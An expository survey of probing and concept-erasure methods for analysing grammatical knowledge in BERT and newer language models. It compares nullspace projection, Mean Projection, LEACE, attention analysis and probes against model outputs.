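The main objection to removing a property is that this also removes information that is merely correlated with it. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even under conditions that should favour the probe. For example, vectors might have one dimension for gender and one for profession. Even if the first dimension alone predicts gender perfectly, a classifier trained to separate men and women by the widest possible margin may partly use profession if the two are correlated among the hardest cases. Projecting out the classifier's direction then removes some information about profession and mixes the rest with gender.

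They tested this on RoBERTa classifiers that they had trained not to use a given property. One classifier detected contradictions between sentences without relying on negation words such as "never", so removing information about negation should have left its accuracy unchanged. But enough rounds of nullspace projection reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

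Removing random directions does not guard against this error, because random directions seldom capture the correlated information. Each round of projection also tends to shorten the vectors, and Kumar and colleagues showed that enough rounds can shrink them to zero. BERT never produces such vectors from real text, so its output may get worse for that reason alone.

Better training data can reduce the first problem. Ravfogel and Prasad's team, for example, chose sentences in which the same word appeared both inside and outside a relative clause, so that their classifiers could not rely on the word itself. Addressing the second problem requires a method that removes fewer directions.

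### Removal with a guarantee

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposed Mean Projection, which computes its directions from the average vector for each label instead of training classifiers repeatedly. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the positions of "key", (2, 1), and "keys", (−1, −1), are the averages for singular and plural nouns. The averages differ by (3, 2), and projecting out that direction moves both to about (0.15, −0.23) in one step, without reducing every vector to zero.

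*LEACE* (2023) proves that equal group averages are enough. A linear classifier's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average vector. If every group has the same average, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the vectors, for any of the usual convex losses. The converse also holds, so linear removal in this sense requires equal averages.

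Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, computes the one that changes the vectors least in mean squared distance:

$$r_{\text{LEACE}}(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors and $W$ rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ keeps only the part correlated with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The formula needs no repeated training. To remove 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT-base, LEACE took out 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection took out 360. For visible words, LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and the most in layer 11. Nullspace projection did the most damage in layer 6, but that damage is hard to attribute to part of speech because so many dimensions were removed.

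Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of the original experiments with all three methods. The table shows how often BERT predicted visible words correctly, with the results of removing the same number of random directions in brackets. BERT scored 94.1% when nothing was removed.

| Property removed | Nullspace projection | Mean Projection | LEACE |
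|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those two results are not evidence that BERT uses the property. With the newer methods, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions, which had almost no effect. The rerun therefore supports the claim that BERT uses parts of speech and dependency labels, but the effects are much smaller than they first appeared. For dependency labels, the drop in performance fell from about 85 points to seven with LEACE.

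The size of the effect still depends on the method. Removing dependency labels lowered performance by about 15 points with Mean Projection, twice as much as with LEACE. Comparing these drops is therefore a poor way to decide which properties BERT relies on most. The figures also come from visible words, where BERT only has to reproduce a word in its input.

### How far to trust the edits

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, but BERT's later layers are not linear and may recover what a linear method missed. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers still recovered it from visible words, with scores only 6 to 13 points below normal. If an intervention leaves BERT's predictions unchanged, that is therefore weak evidence that BERT does not use the property. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can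 hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated.

Even linear scores can keep some information after LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that groups with equal averages can still differ in how their members rank. Suppose the scores are −1, −1 and 2 in one group and 0, 0 and 0 in the other, so both averages are zero. A random member of the second group still outranks a random member of the first two times in three. Removing information across a whole dataset can also leave differences within parts of it. For example, gender might be unrecoverable from biographies in general but still recoverable from nurses' biographies.

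Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well different edits work on BERT's subject-verb agreement. They trained separate probes to check each edited vector, using data in which the number of the subject was independent of the number of the noun next to the verb. An edit's completeness score measures how closely the probe's result for the subject's number matches the intended result. If an edit should turn singular into plural and the probe gives plural a probability of 0.9, its completeness is 0.9. For removal, the goal is an even split between singular and plural. A second score measures how little the edit disturbs the number of the neighbouring noun.

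They combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.64. No method did well in every layer. Edits that changed grammatical number, including AlterRep and gradient-based methods like Tucker and colleagues', were far more reliable than nullspace projection and another removal method. Gradient-based edits worked better in early and middle layers, and linear edits worked better in later layers. The more reliable edits also changed BERT's choice of verb more.

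Canby and colleagues conclude that the most serious criticisms apply mainly to removal, and that researchers should not reject all interventions because of them. But their scores rely on probes, which may process the edited vectors differently from BERT's own layers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same kind of scores to Llama 3 and Pythia, which predict the next word. Its new editing method achieves perfect completeness and beats AlterRep and two gradient-based methods on overall reliability.

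High scores on these tests do not ensure that the edited vectors resemble those the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention push vectors outside their natural range. The shift is harmless if later layers respond to the edited vectors as they would to ordinary ones, but it can mislead researchers if it triggers behaviour that never occurs on real text.

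AlterRep shows how this can happen. In the two-dimensional example, flipping "key" from singular to plural with $\alpha = 1$ moves it from (2, 1) to its mirror image at (−0.4, −2.2), which is the same distance from the origin. With $\alpha = 4$, the setting used in the relative-clause experiments, it moves to (−4, −7), more than three times as far from the origin. The change is less extreme in BERT, where the edit affects only eight of 768 dimensions. Other values of $\alpha$ gave similar trends. Strange vectors alone would not easily explain why BERT chose the wrong verb more often only when the two nouns differed in number.

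## What happens when several methods are put to the same question

Fill-in-the-gap tests, attention analysis and probes can give conflicting results about the same piece of grammar. Each measures a different part of BERT and has its own sources of error.

| | Fill-in-the-gap test | Attention analysis | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Probabilities of candidate words at [MASK] | Weights in chosen heads, or an average over heads | Vectors from one or more layers |
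| What it assumes | The candidates differ only in the property under test | A large weight marks a connection that matters | A simple classifier finds only what BERT has already worked out |
| Overstates knowledge when | Word frequency, names or other clues give the answer away | The best of many heads wins by luck, or a fixed distance would do as well | The probe memorises words or learns the task from its labels |
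| Understates knowledge when | The wording is odd or many words fit the gap | Information takes an indirect route, or averaging hides a specialised head | The probe is too simple, has too few examples or reads the wrong layer |
| Which check helps | Paired sentences that reverse the answer, paraphrases, evenly spread answers | Fixed-distance baseline, random weights, separate sentences for choosing heads | Control task, fixed word vectors, untrained network |

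Published results are hard to compare across methods because the studies usually also use different sentences and models. A few studies have kept the sentences and models the same and changed only the method.

### Five tests of "any" and "ever"

Warstadt, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language*, tried five methods on one rule of English, which governs words like "any" and "ever". Linguists call these words negative polarity items because they need a negative or similar context. "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is acceptable, but "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not. The word that permits the item, such as the negation in the first example, is its licensor. The item also has to be inside the licensor's scope, the part of the sentence that the licensor applies to. "Any cookies haven't been eaten" contains a negation but breaks the rule because "any" is outside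 its scope.

The researchers generated 136,000 sentences covering nine environments that permit such words: adverbs like "rarely", conditionals, "no", "not", "only", quantifiers like "every", embedded questions, direct questions and superlatives. For every environment except direct questions, they made eight versions of each sentence by varying three features. One set starts with "Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery". Changing "whether" to "that" removes the licensor, changing "ever" to "often" removes the item, and moving "ever" in front of "wonder" takes it out of scope. Three of the eight versions are unacceptable. The set contains five minimal pairs. Three differ in the item, one in the licensor and one in scope.

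| Method | What BERT-large had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgements | Classify each sentence as acceptable or not, after fine-tuning | Perfect on the environment used in training, weaker on some new ones |
| Strict pairs | Classify both sentences in a pair correctly | Near perfect for the item, worse for licensor and scope |
| Lenient pairs | Give the acceptable sentence the higher score | Near perfect throughout |
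| Fill-in-the-gap test | Give the acceptable word the higher probability | 76% to 93% for the item, more variable for the licensor |
| Probes | Reveal each of the three features in its frozen vectors | Near perfect for the licensor, inconsistent for scope |

The strict and lenient scores come from the same classifiers. Suppose a classifier scores an acceptable sentence 0.9 and its unacceptable partner 0.6, and counts anything above 0.5 as acceptable. It passes the lenient test because it scores the acceptable sentence higher, but it fails the strict test because it accepts both. Someone who saw only the lenient scores would conclude that BERT had mastered the rule. The other scores differ widely between environments, but the lenient scores don't show this because nearly all of them are at the maximum.

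Warstadt and colleagues trained these classifiers by fine-tuning BERT on sentences labelled for acceptability. Fine-tuning changes BERT's weights, so the scores reflect what BERT can learn from the labels as well as what it already knew. To limit the effect of this learning, they also trained on eight environments and tested on the ninth. The correlation between predicted and true labels (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation) stayed above 0.9 when the ninth environment was conditionals or "not", but was only 0.58 when it was direct questions.

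The fill-in-the-gap test used BERT's own predictions and required no training. BERT recognised licensors especially well in conditionals and with "not" and "only", but did badly with quantifiers and superlatives. Some of the low scores may be due to problems with the test sentences. When people rated a sample, they accepted only 55% of the quantifier sentences that were meant to be acceptable, compared with 90% of those with "no". The test also could not cover scope, because the sentences in a scope pair differ only in word order.

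Only the probes suggested that BERT knew much less about scope than about licensors. But their success with licensors means little, because a baseline that used fixed word vectors and ignored word order was nearly perfect too. It only had to detect that a word like "whether" was present. Scope depends on word order, and BERT beat the baseline on scope.

The probes for scope also had a harder task than the classifiers. They had to detect whether "ever" or its replacement "often" was inside the scope of "whether" or its replacement "that". Scope affects acceptability in only two of the eight versions, those with both a real licensor and a real polarity item. A model could therefore apply the rule perfectly without recording whether "often" is in the scope of "that". This means BERT's near-perfect lenient scores on scope pairs are compatible with its inconsistent probe scores on scope.

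Warstadt and colleagues recommend using several methods, because a good result on one may hide differences that another would reveal, and a poor result may only mean that the task was too hard. Their five methods did not include attention analysis.

### Attention and probes on the same model

Clark and colleagues argued that attention analysis complements work on vectors and outputs. In *Open Sesame*, Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) used both attention and probes to study whether BERT represents a sentence's structure or only its word order.

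One study trained probes to find a sentence's main auxiliary verb. In the training sentences, such as "the cat will sleep", this was always the first auxiliary, so a probe could succeed by picking the first auxiliary. In the test sentences, such as "the cat that can meow will sleep", that rule wrongly picks "can" instead of "will". Probes on BERT-base chose the right word almost every time in layers 4 to 11. This is good evidence that BERT encodes the difference between the main auxiliary and others, because the probes could not have learned it from the training labels alone.

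The same design gave mixed results for subject nouns. In sentences like "the queen bee can sting", probes on the later layers of BERT-base identified "bee" as the subject noun, but probes on BERT-large scored below 50%, and Lin and colleagues could not explain why. In sentences like "the queen's bee can sting", probes on both models did poorly. The researchers suspect that BERT sometimes treats the "'s" as a short form of "is", which would make "queen" look like a subject.

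For attention, they used sentences such as "the cat near the dogs does sleep" and compared the weights linking the verb to each noun. They averaged these weights over all 12 heads in a layer of BERT-base and computed a "confusion score":

$$\mathrm{conf} = -\log_2 \frac{a_{\text{subject}}}{a_{\text{subject}} + a_{\text{other}}}$$

where $a$ is the average weight for each noun. The score is 0 if all the weight goes to the subject and 1 if the two nouns get equal weight.

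| Sentence | Confusion score | Subject's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| the cat near the dog does sleep | 0.97 | 51% |
| the cat near the dogs does sleep | 0.93 | 52% |
| the cat that can comfort the dog does sleep | 0.85 | 55% |
| the cat that can comfort the dogs does sleep | 0.81 | 57% |

The last column converts each average score back into a share. The differences go in the expected direction. A noun that matches the subject in number should be more distracting, and people also find a noun in a prepositional phrase more distracting than one in a relative clause. All the differences are statistically significant, but with 10,000 sentences of each kind, even tiny effects would be significant. A matching number raised the score by only 0.03. For reflexives, the score was close to chance. In "the lord that can hurt the prince could comfort himself", only the lord can be "himself",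 yet such sentences averaged 0.99.

BERT usually picks the right verb form in agreement tests, even though its averaged attention score barely separates the subject from other nouns. This is partly because one specialised head has little effect on the mean of 12. The score also leaves out information that reaches the verb from the subject through other words. A weak attention score is therefore poor evidence that BERT lacks a particular kind of grammatical knowledge.

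Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, also combined the two methods. They took 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four English constructions:

- the resultative ("She painted the wall red")
- caused motion ("He pushed the cart into the garage")
- the ditransitive ("She gave him a book")
- the "way" construction ("He fought his way to the top")

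Linear probes were used to identify the construction from a single vector in BERT-base. Their accuracy was near chance (25%) at layer 1 and above 90% from layer 2 onwards, whether the vector came from [CLS], the subject, the verb, the object or a determiner.

For attention, Liu and Wu added up the weights that each word received from the rest of the sentence and measured how clearly this total separated two constructions:

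$$\mathrm{FDR} = \frac{(\mu_a - \mu_b)^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the total for each construction. The measure was highest for objects, second highest for verbs, and low for subjects and [CLS]. Liu and Wu conclude that BERT spreads information about the construction over the whole sentence but tells constructions apart by focusing its attention on the verb and object.

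The two results are compatible, since information can reach the subject's vector without the subject receiving an unusual amount of attention. But neither shows how BERT tells constructions apart. The attention totals may differ between constructions simply because the constructions have different lengths and word orders. The probe scores are also hard to interpret, because Liu and Wu report neither a control task nor a baseline of fixed word vectors. The "way" construction always contains the word "way". If the object probe used that word's vector, it could identify all 200 of these sentences and guess among the other three constructions, scoring 50% without any knowledge of grammar. This makes the near-chance score at layer 1 puzzling, because BERT's early vectors identify words well.

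### Models trained on shuffled text

Researchers can also compare methods by applying them to a model that should lack the knowledge in question. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained versions of RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia text with the word order disrupted. For one version, they shuffled the words within each sentence so that no word kept its place. For others, they kept short groups of neighbouring words together and shuffled the groups. They trained another version on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so its training text had no real sentences and almost no information about which words go together.

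They then tested the models with probes for dependency parsing and with the three sets of agreement sentences that Goldberg had used on BERT. They adjusted the Wikipedia and nonsense sets to contain equal numbers of singular and plural answers. Each probe was a small network trained on ordinary parsed sentences from the web and scored by the percentage of words for which it found the right parent.

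| Training text | Probe for parents | Agreement, Wikipedia | Agreement, nonsense | Agreement, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 80.4% | 91.2% | 68.7% | 88.1% |
| Groups of up to four words, shuffled | 78.0% | 66.9% | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| Single words, shuffled | 69.3% | 59.0% | 68.1% | 70.7% |
| Words drawn by frequency | 74.2% | 65.4% | 60.9% | 50.1% |

Shuffling groups of up to four words barely lowered the probe's score, but it lowered the score on the Wikipedia agreement test by 24 points. Scores on the nonsense sentences did not separate the models, but they varied so much between training runs (by 12 points for the normal model) that they are weak evidence either way.

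The difference makes sense because the agreement test uses a model's predictions as they are, while the probe gets training of its own. A model trained on shuffled text had no way to learn the agreement rule, since nothing in that text indicates which noun a verb belongs to. But the probe was trained on 12,543 ordinary sentences with labelled parents, and could learn from them how English word order relates to grammar. Even with vectors from a model that had never seen a real sentence, the probe found 74% of parents (last row of the table).

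A simpler probe did not solve the problem. A linear probe on the same web text scored 66.3% on the normal model and 65.7% on the one trained on words drawn by frequency, though the second score varied by about 7 points between runs.

Choosing a task that depends on word order helped more. Sinha and colleagues also ran ten sentence-level tasks. In one, the probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and it scored 81.8% on the normal model and 58.4% on the one trained on shuffled words. But the shuffled model did better, with 83.4% against 75.9%, when the probe had to tell whether the object was singular or plural, which is often clear from the words in a sentence whatever their order.

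The shuffled models also did well on practical tasks after fine-tuning on normal text. The model trained on fully shuffled sentences scored only 3.3 points lower on average. Sinha and colleagues conclude that models like BERT succeed on such tasks mainly because they learn which words occur together. The agreement tests show that normal training teaches models more about grammar, but these tasks seldom require that knowledge.

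### Grammaticality in newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested whether probes on the vectors of models that predict the next word separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the models' string probabilities do. They reached different results.

In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang and colleagues took 50,000 ordinary sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling a stretch of five words. As a probe, they trained a logistic classifier to tell the originals from the copies using the vector at the last token. They then tested it on minimal pairs from BLiMP, whose errors are much subtler. The probe was right 80% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 75% to 80% for probability adjusted for sentence length. The probe did better in all six models, by 1 to 13 points.

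The order reversed on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where probability beat the probe. This suggests that the probe responds more specifically to grammar. The probe's scores also correlated only weakly with probability on BLiMP (0.23 to 0.31), so it was not just measuring the probability the model assigned to a sentence.

The advantage also depended on the type of grammar. For words like "any" and "ever", the probe ranked 80% to 91% of pairs correctly, and probability ranked 67% to 72% correctly. But for ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out repeated words, probability did better, with 82% to 89% against the probe's 71% to 78%. An overall score would hide this difference, as it did in the comparison of five methods on BERT.

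In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim compared their probe with probability on BLiMP pairs in 25 models. Depending on the model, the probe scored between 13.4 points lower and 6.9 points higher than probability. Its lead tended to be greater in larger models, and the correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.79.

Their probe was much simpler. It takes the average vector of the grammatical training sentences, $\mu_1$, and that of the ungrammatical ones, $\mu_0$, and scores a new sentence with vector $x$ by

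$$g(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x), \qquad \theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

where $\sigma$ again squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A logistic classifier can learn to ignore unreliable dimensions, but this probe cannot. Suppose that grammatical sentences average one unit higher than ungrammatical ones on two dimensions, and that the second dimension varies ten times as much for unrelated reasons. The simple probe gives both dimensions equal weight, so the second drowns out the first. A logistic classifier would rely mostly on the first.

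Li and Kim attribute their lower scores to this simplicity and to their choice of layer. They always used the last layer, while Wang and colleagues picked the best layer for each model, usually one near the middle. Li and Kim also fitted each probe on 1,600 example sentences from the linguistics literature, a small fraction of what Wang and colleagues used. Li and Kim included models with as few as 14 million parameters, whereas the smallest in the other study had about a billion. Their negative scores come from small models that Wang and colleagues did not test.

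Li and Kim also checked whether their probe was detecting probability. They trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn to give the wrong answers. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. They also read the vector just before the word that made a sentence ungrammatical, before any error had appeared, and the probes found nothing beyond noise. These checks make it unlikely that the probe relied on probability or on clues earlier in the sentence.

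Li and Kim suggest that some grammatical information in a model's vectors does not reach its output probabilities, so probability alone may understate what the model represents. However, the amount by which a probe outperforms probability does not directly measure this missing information. The probe is trained with labels to detect grammar, while probability reflects everything that makes a sentence likely, including its meaning. A probe could therefore score higher even if the model used all its grammatical information in its predictions.

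### When a probe finds more than a model states

The gap can be larger when researchers compare probes with a model's answers to questions. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested factual questions using a definition of knowledge that applies to both a model's outputs and its internal computations. It found that language models consistently encode more factual knowledge than they express, though the difference varies. In an extreme case, a model's internal scores identified the right answer perfectly, but the model was very unlikely to produce that answer even once in repeated attempts.

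McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, looked for a similar gap in two tasks, matching short stories that illustrate the same proverb and matching phrases with parallel structure in Augustine's Latin sermons. They trained probes on Llama 3 models and asked the models directly to rate 20 candidates. The score, mean average precision, is 1 if every true match ranks above every other candidate.

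| Method | Parallel stories | Parallel phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B), best probe | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 (1B), asked directly | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 0.82 | 0.90 |

For phrases, the probe on Llama scored about five times as high as the model's own answers. McGovern and colleagues take this to mean that Llama encodes the structure but cannot use it when asked. Their own baseline casts doubt on this, because a ranking based only on the distance between phrases scored 0.98, higher than the probe. Parallel phrases usually appear close together in a sermon, and adding Llama's vectors to the distance did not meaningfully improve the score.

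The direct question did not include this clue. The researchers shuffled the candidates to hide their positions and gave the model only 50 tokens of context, whereas the vectors came from the whole sermon. Nearby phrases may have similar vectors simply because they share a context. Ranking the phrases by vector similarity, without a trained probe, already scored 0.89. The gap in this case therefore probably comes much more from a clue that only the vectors contained than from what the probe learned.

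The matching scores for stories also need careful interpretation. When prompted directly, Llama ranked a true match above a wrong candidate slightly less than half the time, so its score of 0.35 is no better than guessing. The probe's similar score may mean that neither method found any knowledge of the parallels.

In other cases, the probe's training can create the whole gap. Sinha and colleagues trained a model on words drawn by frequency, so its training text contained no grammar to learn. The model chose the right verb form in 50% of the template pairs, which is chance, while a probe on its vectors found 74% of parents. This gap doesn't show that the model knows grammar but cannot express it. For other models, a low score on a control task would make it less likely that the probe's training explains the gap, and so would a large lead over the same probe on an untrained network.
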